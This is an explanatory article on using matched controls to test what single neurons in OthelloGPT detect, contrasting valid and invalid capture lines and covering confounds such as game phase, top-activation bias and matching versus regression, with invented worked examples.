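# Matched controls and confounds in studies of single neurons: comparing valid and invalid lines in Othello models

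## Othello, OthelloGPT and the activation of a neuron

A matched control is a comparison case that lacks the property under study but is the same as the main case in other respects that could affect the measurement. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what the internal parts of a trained neural network do, use matched controls to find out what a single neuron detects. They compare the neuron's output on inputs that have some property with its output on inputs that lack it. A higher output on the first group suggests that the neuron detects the property. This is weak evidence on its own, because the two groups almost always differ in other ways, and the neuron may respond to one of those.

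The board game Othello is convenient for studying this problem because a program can work out the exact position after every move. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Some of its thousands of neurons appear to respond when a particular move would capture discs, but they might instead respond to a fuller board or a longer row of discs. Researchers can use the exact positions to test these explanations.

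### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs on the centre squares, each colour on one diagonal, and Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require every move to capture. The player puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight run of one or more opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The whole run then changes colour. The run may go in any of eight directions (up, down, left, right and the four diagonals), and one new disc can capture in several directions at once, according to the handbook from KDE, a free-software project.

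A player must capture if possible. Otherwise they pass, and the opponent moves again. The game ends when neither side can move, and since 60 squares are empty at the start, no game has more than 60 moves. Captured discs change colour but stay on the board.

The board below shows the position after Black opens at C4, with White to play. In papers on OthelloGPT, a square's letter usually gives its row and its digit gives its column. X is a black disc and O is a white disc. The question mark is on C3 and the exclamation mark is on B4, two empty squares where White might want to move.

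```
    1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
A   . . . . . . . .
B   . . . ! . . . .
C   . . ? X . . . .
D   . . . X X . . .
E   . . . X O . . .
F   . . . . . . . .
G   . . . . . . . .
H   . . . . . . . .
```

The candidate square is the square where White might move. A line consists of the squares that extend from it in one of the eight directions, and the line length is the number of opposing discs in the unbroken run that starts next to the candidate square. A line is valid if a run of at least one opposing disc is followed by a disc of the player to move, so that the move would capture the run. It is invalid if the run is followed by an empty square or reaches the edge of the board. If the neighbouring square is empty or holds the player's own disc, there is no run, and the line is neither valid nor invalid.

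| Candidate square | Direction | Run of black discs | What ends the run | Line length | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | diagonally down and right | D4 | white disc on E5 | 1 | valid |
| C3 | right | C4 | empty square C5 | 1 | invalid |
| B4 | down | C4, D4, E4 | empty square F4 | 3 | invalid |

White may move to C3, because a move is legal if any one of its lines is valid. The move turns the disc on D4 white and leaves the disc on C4 black. White may not move to B4, although three black discs stand in a row beneath it. A neuron that responded only to the length of the longest run of black discs starting next to a square would give a higher output for the illegal move, B4, where that run is three discs long, than for C3, where it is one disc long.

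The example also shows that a move can be legal even when one line from its square is invalid, as with C3 and the line to its right. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, count 15 to 18 patterns per square that would each make a move there legal, and 1,036 on the whole board. A researcher therefore has to say whether a neuron is supposed to represent one valid line, any of several valid lines, or the legality of the square.

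### OthelloGPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to continue lists of moves. It is the same kind of network as current language models but much smaller, with about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is the 60 playable squares (a widely used copy of the model has a 61st token for a pass). The training data were 20 million synthetic games in which a program picked legal moves at random. The model was not given a board, the rules, or even the fact that C4 lies below B4. Because every legal move was equally likely in the training games, the best prediction the model can make is to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, regardless of how good they are as play.

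On games outside the training set, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. Memorizing whole games does not explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. But errors add up over a full game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the model generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 were legal throughout.

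Inside, the model turns each move of the list into a vector of 512 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. There are eight layers, and each has two parts. The attention heads, eight per layer, bring in information from earlier moves. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on the vector at a single position and adds its result:

after attention = stream + output of the attention heads

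after the layer = after attention + output of the MLP

After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next move.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron is one unit in an MLP layer. OthelloGPT has 2,048 of them in each layer, 16,384 in all. Researchers name them by layer and number, counting from zero, so that L5N415 is neuron 415 in the sixth layer. At each position the neuron takes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the residual stream, which the model has first rescaled to a standard size, and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

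activation = GELU(w · x + b)

Here x is the rescaled vector, w is the neuron's 512 input weights and b is a constant. The formula gives a single number, the activation, and a neuron has one activation for every move of every game. The neuron multiplies its activation by a second set of 512 weights, its output weights, and adds the result to the residual stream.

GELU leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. A sum of 3 gives an activation of about 3.0, a sum of −3 gives about −0.004, and no sum gives less than about −0.17. This is one reason a single neuron's activations can be so unequal in size. Many inputs give activations close to zero, while the rest give activations spread over a long range above it.

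A blog post by alfredclwong (2025) gives the example of L5N415. According to its weights, this neuron activates strongly when F2 is empty, F3 holds a disc of the opponent and F4 holds a disc of the player to move, and it then makes the model more likely to predict F2 as a legal move. That pattern is a valid line of length 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three conditions adds 2 to the sum and that b is −4. When all three hold, the sum is 2 and the activation is 1.95. With two the activation is 0, and with one it is −0.05. If the residual stream represents the same three conditions more strongly on a few boards, so that each adds 3, the sum and the activation are both 5 on those boards. That is about two and a half times the usual activation for the same pattern, so a few such boards can raise the neuron's average.

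Many studies therefore reduce the activation to "on" or "off". In one version of their analysis in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) count a neuron as on when its activation exceeds a tenth of its maximum over the training set. This cut-off is simple, but it depends on the single most extreme example, so doubling the maximum would double the threshold. The first move of a game also needs separate treatment. Cao and colleagues found that the residual-stream vector had a length of about 300 there, against about 23 at every other position, and they excluded the first move when measuring how the vector changes from move to move.

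### Reading the board as "mine", "theirs" and "empty"

To predict legal moves from a list of earlier ones, the model has to keep some track of the discs. Researchers look for that information with linear probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. An Othello probe has three vectors of 512 numbers for each square, one per possible state. The dot product of each vector with the residual stream gives a score for that state, and the probe predicts the state with the highest score. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, count 64 × 3 = 192 of these vectors, or directions, for the whole board.

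Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty, but the error rate never fell below 20%. A nonlinear probe reduced it to 1.7%, so the information was there in some form. Part of the explanation came from a single neuron. Nanda noticed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that L5N1393 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 when Black was to move, and to the reverse when White was to move. (Nanda numbers the columns from 0.) Both cases are the same pattern relative to the player to move, with an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own on E2.

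The model encodes each disc as "mine" or "theirs", where "mine" means the colour of the player to move. Some papers write "yours" for "theirs". A linear probe for black cannot work on this encoding because the direction for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer with "mine" and "theirs" as labels, against about 75% with black and white.

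A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, warn that probes can pick up spurious correlations, and a similar problem affects comparisons of neurons. To test whether the model uses the information, Nanda and colleagues changed the residual stream along the probe's directions, as if a disc had switched sides, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.10 wrong moves per position, against 2.72 when they left the stream unchanged, which shows that the model uses this representation of the board.

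### Features, nuisance variables and matched pairs

A feature is the property of the input that someone claims a neuron detects. For L5N415, the claimed feature is the valid line from F2 through F3 to F4. A nuisance variable is any other property that may change the activation, such as line length, occupancy (the number of filled squares on the whole board or a stated set of squares), or game phase (how far the game has gone, which researchers usually measure by the move index).

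Each move in Othello adds one disc and none ever leaves, so the board holds *t* + 4 discs after *t* moves, and whole-board occupancy and move index carry the same information. Occupancy on a smaller set of squares can differ between boards at the same move index, since two boards with 30 discs each can have quite different numbers of discs along one row.

Game phase can affect a neuron's activation. Lin and colleagues found neurons whose activation depends more on the move number than on which moves the players made, and called them clock neurons. Cao and colleagues describe move number as the strongest nuisance variable in one of their experiments.

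A nuisance variable becomes a confound when its distribution differs between the two groups being compared, because it can then produce a false difference. For example, nobody can move to the corner square A1 in the first few moves, and moves there become more likely late in the game. Boards on which A1 has a valid line are therefore mostly late boards, while a random set of other boards comes from all stages. A clock neuron whose activation rises through the game would score higher on the first group and would look like a detector of valid lines from the corner. If both groups had the same mix of early and late boards, the move number would still make the activations vary, but it would no longer raise them more in one group than in the other.

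The set of games can also introduce a confound. Cao and colleagues found that their file of about a million random games had been sorted alphabetically and cut off at a size limit, so one opening move began 10.78% of the games instead of the 25% that the board's symmetry requires. This imbalance, which is unrelated to the model, can skew the average for a particular square.

A matched pair is one example with the property and one without it, chosen to have the same values for stated nuisance variables. For a claim about valid lines, the pair could be a board where the line is valid and another where it is invalid, with the same line length and move index. Any difference between the two activations then cannot be due to line length or move index.

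A game makes such pairs possible because the properties of each position can be computed exactly. A short program replays the moves to recover the true board, then computes the length of every line and the occupancy of any set of squares. Singh and colleagues describe each position by 320 yes-or-no facts: the state of each of the 64 squares (192 facts), which square the last move filled (64), and which discs it turned over (64). The replay also shows whose turn it is. The move lists do not mark passes, so working out the turn by counting odd and even moves goes wrong once a player has passed, which would swap the labels "mine" and "theirs".

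The true board is a better basis for matching than the board decoded by a probe. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes become less accurate near the end of the game, so errors in the decoded board would depend on game phase. A program can compute the true board exactly from the moves. For ordinary text, a program can count the words in a sentence, but none can compute an exact value for its tone or topic. Nanda lists this among the differences between Othello and language, along with the game's rigid syntax and the fact that the current board contains everything relevant about the moves so far.

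Even exact computation controls only for the variables that someone has thought to list. OthelloGPT receives moves, not boards, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a pair matched on every square can still differ in the order of play. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a version of the model trained on championship games predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

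## Why an unpaired comparison can misname a neuron

The simplest way to test whether a neuron detects valid lines is to average its activation over all the valid lines in a set of games, do the same for all the invalid lines, and subtract. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call the result the mean activation difference:

gap = mean activation on valid lines − mean activation on invalid lines

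The comparison is unpaired because no valid line is matched with an invalid one. The gap between the two groups therefore depends both on how the neuron responds to validity and on how the boards in the two groups differ.

### The arithmetic of a false difference

Suppose that game phase is the only nuisance variable and that it has two values, early and late. Let V be the share of valid lines that come from late boards and I the share of invalid lines that do. The gap then splits into two parts:

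gap = effect + (V − I) × (late activation − early activation)

The effect is the average difference between valid and invalid lines in the same phase, with each phase weighted by its number of valid lines. The two activations in the last bracket are averages over invalid lines. The mix term, after the plus sign, would be the same if the neuron did not respond to validity. It is zero only if valid and invalid lines have the same share of late boards or if the neuron's activation on invalid lines does not change with phase.

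The numbers in the next table are invented. In case A, a neuron outputs 0.2 on early boards and 1.0 on late ones, whether or not the line is valid. In case B, the neuron responds to validity, with activation 0.10 higher on valid lines in both phases.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid lines from late boards | 80% | 30% |
| Invalid lines from late boards | 30% | 80% |
| Mean on valid lines | 0.84 | 0.54 |
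| Mean on invalid lines | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Gap | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| True effect | 0 | +0.10 |
| Mix term | +0.40 | −0.40 |

The mean for valid lines in case A is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The whole gap between the groups comes from the larger share of late boards among valid lines, so the neuron only appears to detect valid lines. In case B the mean for valid lines is 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.54. The neuron responds more to valid lines at every stage of the game, but the difference between the means has the wrong sign, so a researcher who looked only at the means would call it a detector of invalid lines.

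Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox*, Pearson described it in 1899 and Yule in 1903, but the name comes from a 1951 paper by Simpson. The encyclopedia gives the example of a treatment that seems worth giving to a man or to a woman, but not to a patient whose gender the doctor does not know.

### Signals that follow the time of the game

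Real networks contain signals like the one in case A, such as L0N18, a clock neuron in OthelloGPT's first layer. Lin and colleagues found evidence that clock neurons respond to the positional encoding, a vector that encodes each move's position in the list. They suggest that the model uses these neurons to raise or lower the probability of squares that tend to become legal at particular stages, though they did not work out how.

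Singh and colleagues found that the neurons whose activations follow explicit rules about the board are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, counting from zero. These neurons read the residual stream that L0N18 adds to, so a neuron that responds to a valid line could also have a higher activation late in the game, as in case B.

A chess study shows how high a score the stage of the game can produce. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used a transformer with the same architecture as OthelloGPT, trained on 16 million human games written as text in the style "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". They studied the units of sparse autoencoders, also called dictionaries, rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the residual-stream vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Each direction is a unit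 with its own activation, so the same questions apply to it as to a neuron.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether they could reconstruct the chessboard from these units. For each statement, such as "there is a knight on f3", they used 1,000 games to find the units for which the statement was true at least 95% of the time the unit was active. They then used those units to predict the boards of another 1,000 games. They scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls when pieces are missing or wrong.

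A dictionary trained on the output of the first layer scored 0.52, even though linear probes find very little information about the board there. When Karvonen and colleagues stopped counting pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. At the start of move 2, 30 of the 32 pieces are still where they began, whatever the players have done, so a unit that is active near the beginning of the text can predict most of the board from its place in the text alone. Leaving out the starting squares and the blank ones lowered a linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98, which suggests that the control has little effect on a genuine result.

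They also trained probes on a copy of the chess model with random weights. This copy has learned nothing about chess, so a probe can only use what is already in the text, such as the move number or the notation for castling.

| Property of the position | F1, trained model | F1, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
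| The player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Players lose the right to castle as the game goes on, so the move number alone is a good guide to whether they still have it. How common a property is also affects a probe's score. If the player had a queen in 75% of positions, a probe that always answered "yes" would score 0.86. The castling score of 0.89 would look like strong evidence to anyone who had not seen the trained model's score or did not know that the weights were random.

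The Othello results are a reason for similar caution. Karvonen and colleagues looked for the single unit that best indicated each disc on the board. The average F1 of these units was 0.52 for the trained model and 0.27 for one with random weights. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the chess controls and report finding no equivalent of the starting-square control in benchmarks for general language models.

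### Why more data does not help

A larger sample reduces random error. It does not change the mix of boards in each group. Suppose that a researcher measures the neuron in case A on 100 valid and 100 invalid lines. The standard error of the gap is about 0.05, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.50. With 10,000 lines in each group the interval shrinks to between 0.39 and 0.41. The true effect is zero, so the extra data have made the researcher more certain of a wrong answer. (The calculation treats lines as independent. Lines from the same game resemble each other, so a realistic interval would be wider, but its centre would still be 0.40.)

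Sample size causes a related problem when researchers check whether two groups are similar. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, a review of methods used in medicine and the social sciences, advises against using significance tests for this. In a small sample, even a large difference between the groups may not be statistically significant. Discarding control cases at random can therefore make the groups seem more similar, because the smaller sample weakens the test.

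Stuart instead recommends the standardized difference, the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation in the group with the property. For the share of late boards in case A, this is (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 1.25, and it stays about the same however many lines the researcher collects. According to one guideline Stuart cites, regression adjustment becomes untrustworthy when the standardized difference exceeds 0.25.

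### Looking only at the highest activations

Many researchers collect the inputs that give a neuron its highest activations and ask what those inputs have in common, without calculating a gap. Automated tools often start the same way. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the parts of language models, come from a method that relies on top-activating texts. Another method in the paper draws 15 texts from the 1,000 highest activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) applies the approach to image models and selects 20 images per neuron, but it then tests the proposed description on newly generated images.

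This selection can introduce the same confound. Take the neuron from case A and suppose there are 1,000 lines of each kind:

| | Late boards (activation 1.0) | Early boards (activation 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid lines | 800 | 200 |
| Invalid lines | 300 | 700 |

All of the highest activations come from late boards, where 800 of the 1,100 lines are valid. Someone who looked at 20 of these lines would see about 15 valid ones and might dismiss the other five as noise. They would miss the 200 valid lines on early boards, where the activation of only 0.2 would show that the description is wrong.

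Oikarinen and colleagues explain that judging a description only on a neuron's top inputs measures recall, the share of those inputs that fit the description. It does not measure precision, the share of all inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. In a small example, a neuron is active on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The descriptions "pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, but the precision is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

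They then tested 18 such scores on neurons in vision and language models. In one test, they started with a correct description and added random inputs to the set labelled as fitting it, until the set was twice as large. A useful score should fall, but recall did not fall for any neuron. In another test, they removed half of the correct labels at random. This should also lower a useful score, but the mean activation difference fell noticeably for only about 60% of neurons. The difference can barely change when the property is rare. If 1% of inputs have the property, and the neuron outputs 1 on those and 0 elsewhere, the difference is 1. After half the labels are removed, the mean is still 1 for the labelled inputs and only 0.005 for all the others, so the difference is 0.995.

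Correlation between the description and the activation over all inputs passed both tests, and its score fell for more than 99% of neurons in each. But it failed when half of the sample came from the highest activations and half from random inputs, a design earlier studies had used to save effort. With that sample, the score fell for only 60% of neurons when Oikarinen and colleagues added the false labels. For similar reasons, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses correlation over all inputs to evaluate descriptions with human raters.

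A description can score well because of a confound. The neuron in the table above ignores validity, yet validity correlates with its activation at 0.50, which might look respectable, while "late board" correlates at 1. A researcher would discover this only by considering game phase as a rival description and scoring it on the same data.

The choice of dataset can also determine what the top examples have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model. They use "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of its final-layer vector for each sentence, not MLP units. Among questions from Quora, the sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking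 objects out of pockets and bags.

Two annotators looked at sets of the ten sentences that scored highest on one of BERT's coordinates, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets. They did so in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not just imagining patterns. But they also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions in the same space. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT groups similar sentences together. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they have something in common even if the direction has no general meaning.

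*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares texts from the lower end, the middle and the upper end of a neuron's activations, and finds that their subject matter changes across that range. A description based on the upper end alone would miss this.

### Matching, stratification and regression

Researchers can deal with a known confound in several ways. Matching keeps only the lines that have a partner from the same phase. Stratification sorts all the lines into bands, such as early and late, measures the gap within each band and averages the results. Regression fits an equation to all the data at once:

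activation = a + b × valid + c × move index

Here "valid" is 1 for a valid line and 0 for an invalid one, and b is the estimated effect of validity. If "late" (also 1 or 0) replaces the move index, all three methods give the correct answers for the invented cases, 0 for case A and 0.10 for case B. Their answers can differ when the nuisance variable has more than two values.

Stratification leaves more bias when the bands are wide. Suppose a neuron does not respond to validity, but its activation rises by 0.015 with every move. If the valid lines in the "late" band come six moves later on average than the invalid ones, a false difference of 0.09 remains within that band. Narrower bands reduce the problem. Stuart cites Cochran's 1968 result that five bands remove at least 90% of the bias from a single continuous variable. In Othello, a researcher could treat each of the 60 moves as its own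 band, although some bands would then contain few valid or few invalid lines.

The average effect also depends on how the bands are weighted. Suppose the effect of validity is 0.30 on early boards and zero on late ones. With the shares from case A, weighting the bands by the number of valid lines gives an average of 0.06, while weighting them by the number of all lines gives 0.135 if there are equally many valid and invalid lines. Both are correct, but the first is the average effect for the valid lines in the data and the second is the average for all the lines, so a paper needs to state which one it reports.

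Regression uses every line and can handle many variables, but it assumes a shape for the relationship. Another invented neuron shows what can happen if the shape is wrong. It ignores validity, is off at move 10 and is fully on by move 30:

| Move index | Activation | Share of valid lines | Share of invalid lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 30 | 1 | 0% | 80% |
| 50 | 1 | 80% | 0% |

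The mean activation is 0.8 in both groups, so the raw gap is zero, which happens to be correct. With equal numbers of valid and invalid lines, the regression estimates that activation rises by 0.03 per move. The valid lines come 16 moves later on average, so this slope predicts that their mean will be 0.48 higher. Because the means are equal, the regression gives b = −0.48, and the adjustment creates a false effect in which validity strongly lowers the activation. Stuart warns of this, citing studies in which linear regression increased the bias when the true relationship was even moderately nonlinear and the groups were far apart.

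Matching on the move index would produce pairs only at move 10, where the difference is zero. It would drop 80% of the lines, and the researcher would see that the data contain no comparison at moves 30 and 50. Stuart gives this visibility as one of the main advantages of matching. Standard regression checks do not test for such a lack of overlap, and the fitted line extends across the gap.

However, good matches become scarce as the number of variables grows. In a 1947 study that Stuart mentions, Chapin had groups of 671 and 523 people, but only 23 pairs agreed exactly on six characteristics. Looser matching keeps more cases, for example by matching on bands of a variable or on the propensity score, which here would be the estimated probability that a line is valid given its nuisance variables. Othello researchers can also generate more games, or fill a fixed quota of valid and invalid lines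 at each move index. Dropping unmatched cases often reduces precision less than expected, because the precision of a comparison depends largely on the size of the smaller group.

Stuart holds that matching and regression work best together, with matching making the groups similar and regression correcting the small differences that remain. Both methods also partly correct for an omitted confound if it is correlated with a variable that is included. Stuart still advises including any variable that might matter, because an unnecessary one usually adds only a little random error, while a missing confound can bias the result badly.

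Some variables cannot be separated from the property being studied. In Stuart's example, every heavy drug user in a group of adolescents is also a heavy drinker, so no comparison can isolate the effect of the drugs. Similarly, a valid line in Othello always ends in a filled square, while many invalid lines end in an empty one. Pairs made from these lines always differ in whether the end square is filled, so a neuron that responds to filled squares would still look like a detector of valid lines after matching on length and move index. The neuron L1N421 may be responding to filled squares in this way.

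## How to build matched pairs of valid and invalid lines

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have matched valid and invalid lines on occupancy, game phase and line length together, so this section uses a constructed example. Published studies have used parts of the method. Cao and colleagues compared moves from the same position, which keeps occupancy and game phase equal, but in one of their main experiments the control was another legal move, not an invalid line. Singh and colleagues compared patterns of three squares at equal distances from the centre of the board, but do not mention matching on game phase. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, defines each rule by an end square, a direction and a number of discs to turn over, then compares a neuron's mean activation when the rule is true with its mean in all other cases. The number of discs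 is fixed when the rule is true but varies in the other cases.

### One activation per position

Each line being compared is defined by a position, a candidate square and a direction. A program replays each game and searches outward from every empty square for runs of opposing discs. For each run, it records the game, the number of moves played, the player to move, the candidate square, the direction, the line length and what ends the run. It labels the line valid or invalid based on what ends the run.

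A neuron has only one activation per position, which all the lines in that position share. After Black opens at C4, for example, the square C3 has a valid line on the diagonal and an invalid line to the right. Pairing these two lines would give an activation difference of zero, whatever the neuron detects. The two lines in a pair therefore have to come from different positions.

The two lines in a pair should also share the candidate square and the direction, because many neurons in OthelloGPT are specific to one place. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes a rule in the early layers that does not carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and neurons in the middle and late layers that identify the configurations that make one particular move legal, with F1 scores above 0.99.

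Pooling all the squares can hide such a neuron. A capture needs at least two squares beyond the candidate square, and the board has 304 combinations of a playable square and a direction with that much room. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 higher for valid lines than for invalid ones in one of these combinations, and does not depend on validity in the other 303. The average difference across all 304, weighted equally, is then less than 0.007, and a researcher would probably conclude that the neuron ignores validity.

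For a neuron such as L5N415, the square and direction are easy to choose because its weights suggest F2 and rightward. Fixing both also limits each position to at most one line. If a claim covers several squares, the program can pick one line at random from each position, so that the same activation does not enter the data several times under different labels.

Positions in which the player to move has no legal move need to be left out. Cao and colleagues skipped them because the board program they used then accepts squares where the opponent could capture, so its labels would be for the wrong player.

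### Occupancy and game phase

The board holds 4 + *t* discs after *t* moves, so two lines with the same number of moves also have the same total number of discs. Listing both in a balance table adds no further check. For the same reason, no sample of OthelloGPT games can separate a neuron that responds to the total number of discs from one that responds to the move number.

The formula counts moves, but in some datasets a token's position in the list can differ from the number of moves. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a token marks every pass, and games that finish early are filled up to 60 turns with pass tokens. The number of discs is then 4 plus the number of tokens minus the number of passes. A researcher with a model trained on such games could compare positions that have the same number of discs but different token numbers,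 to test whether a clock neuron tracks token position or the number of discs. The file of games that Cao and colleagues used doesn't allow this comparison, because every game has exactly 60 moves and nothing marks a pass.

The researcher therefore has to match on occupancy in one part of the board. For lines that run right from F2, a reasonable choice is the seven neighbouring squares that are not on the line: E1, E2, E3, F1, G1, G2 and G3. This controls for the possibility that the neuron responds to crowding around F2. In the example below, "local occupancy" means the number of filled squares among these seven.

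### Finding partners

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the candidate square, the direction and the variables to match on before looking at any activations.
2. Divide the lines into cells. All the lines in a cell have the same line length, the same local occupancy and the same answer to whether another line makes the move legal. Their move numbers fall in the same band, such as 10 to 14.
3. Within each cell, pair valid lines with invalid ones at random, using each position only once.
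4. Drop the lines that have no partner and count them.
5. Compare the two groups on every variable before and after matching, in a balance table.
6. Subtract the activation on the invalid line from the activation on the valid line in each pair.

Statisticians call matching within such cells coarsened exact matching, a method that Iacus, King and Porro developed for the social sciences. The researcher decides in advance how far the two lines in a pair may differ on each variable. If the bands are five moves wide, the lines can differ by at most four moves. Matching on a propensity score doesn't set these limits, because two lines can have the same estimated probability of being valid for different reasons, one because its board comes late in the game and the other because its run is short.

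Using each position once prevents a single unusual board from entering many pairs. In a cell with 40 valid lines and one invalid line, reusing the invalid line would produce 40 pairs, and all 40 differences would depend on the neuron's activation on that line. Choosing the pairs before looking at the activations prevents a researcher from trying several sets of pairs and keeping the one with the clearest result.

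The next table applies the steps to an invented neuron and 14 invented lines running right from F2. The neuron's activation is the sum of 0.01 for each move played, 0.1 for each filled square among the seven neighbours, and 0.3 if the line is valid. The correct answer for the effect of validity is therefore 0.30.

| Pair | Line length | Local occupancy | Another valid line | Moves played (valid, invalid) | Activation (valid, invalid) | Difference |
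|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | no | 12, 11 | 0.72, 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | no | 23, 22 | 0.93, 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | yes | 31, 30 | 1.01, 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | no | 38, 36 | 1.18, 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | yes | 44, 41 | 1.34, 1.01 | 0.33 |
| Valid, no partner | 3 | 7 | no | 52 | 1.52 | |
| Invalid, no partner | 1 | 2 | no | 14 | 0.34 | |
| Invalid, no partner | 2 | 2 | no | 13 | 0.33 | |
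| Invalid, no partner | 1 | 1 | no | 17 | 0.27 | |

Without matching, the mean is 1.117 for the six valid lines and 0.568 for the eight invalid ones, a gap of 0.549. The later boards in the valid group account for about 0.10 of the excess over 0.30, and their fuller surroundings account for about 0.15. With matching, the mean of the five paired differences is 0.316. The valid lines still come 1.6 moves later on average within the bands, which causes the remaining error of 0.016.

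The table below shows the balance for the same lines. Both columns of standardized differences use the standard deviation of all six valid lines, so a change in spread cannot look like better balance.

| Variable | Before matching (valid, invalid) | Standardized difference | After matching (valid, invalid) | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves played | 33.3, 23.0 | 0.71 | 29.6, 28.0 | 0.11 |
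| Local occupancy | 4.8, 3.4 | 0.99 | 4.4, 4.4 | 0 |
| Line length | 1.7, 1.4 | 0.36 | 1.4, 1.4 | 0 |
| Another valid line | 33%, 25% | 0.16 | 40%, 40% | 0 |
| Number of lines | 6, 8 | | 5, 5 | |

After matching, every standardized difference is below the guideline of 0.25 that Stuart cites. But a balance table compares group averages, which can agree even when the boards within each pair differ. If nobody has passed, Black is to move after an even number of moves, so Black is to move on three of the five valid boards and three of the five invalid ones. In four of the five pairs, however, the player to move differs between the two boards. If the neuron's activation were higher for Black, this would not change the mean difference here, but it would make the individual differences vary more. Matching on the player to move, as Cao and colleagues did, would remove that variation.

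### Same length or same filled squares

Line length is harder to match than the other variables because it is tied to the definition of a valid line. The run contains all the consecutive opposing discs, so any disc on the square after it must be the player's own. For a given length, a line is therefore valid exactly when that square is on the board and occupied.

Two lines of equal length, one valid and one invalid, therefore always differ in whether the square after the run holds a disc, and more data cannot produce an exception. If the lines also share the candidate square and the direction, the invalid run must be followed by an empty square. If it reached the edge of the board, the valid run would too, leaving no room for the disc that makes that line valid.

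An invalid line that fills the same squares as a valid one must differ from it in length. A valid line with *k* opposing discs followed by the player's own disc fills *k* + 1 squares in a row. An invalid line can fill the same squares only if all *k* + 1 discs belong to the opponent and an empty square or the edge follows. The diagram shows both controls for a valid line of length 2. T is an opponent's disc ("theirs"), M is a disc of the player to move ("mine"), and the question mark is the candidate square.

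```
                       F2  F3  F4  F5  F6
Valid line             ?   T   T   M   .
Same length            ?   T   T   .   .
Same filled squares    ?   T   T   T   .
Own disc first         ?   M   T   M   .
```

The last row is an extra control. It doesn't meet the definition of an invalid line used here because no run of opposing discs starts next to F2. The next table gives the outputs of four simple invented neurons on these rows.

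| What the neuron responds to | Valid line | Same length | Same filled squares | Own disc first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of filled squares, F3 to F6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Line length | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Own disc on F5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Valid line | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

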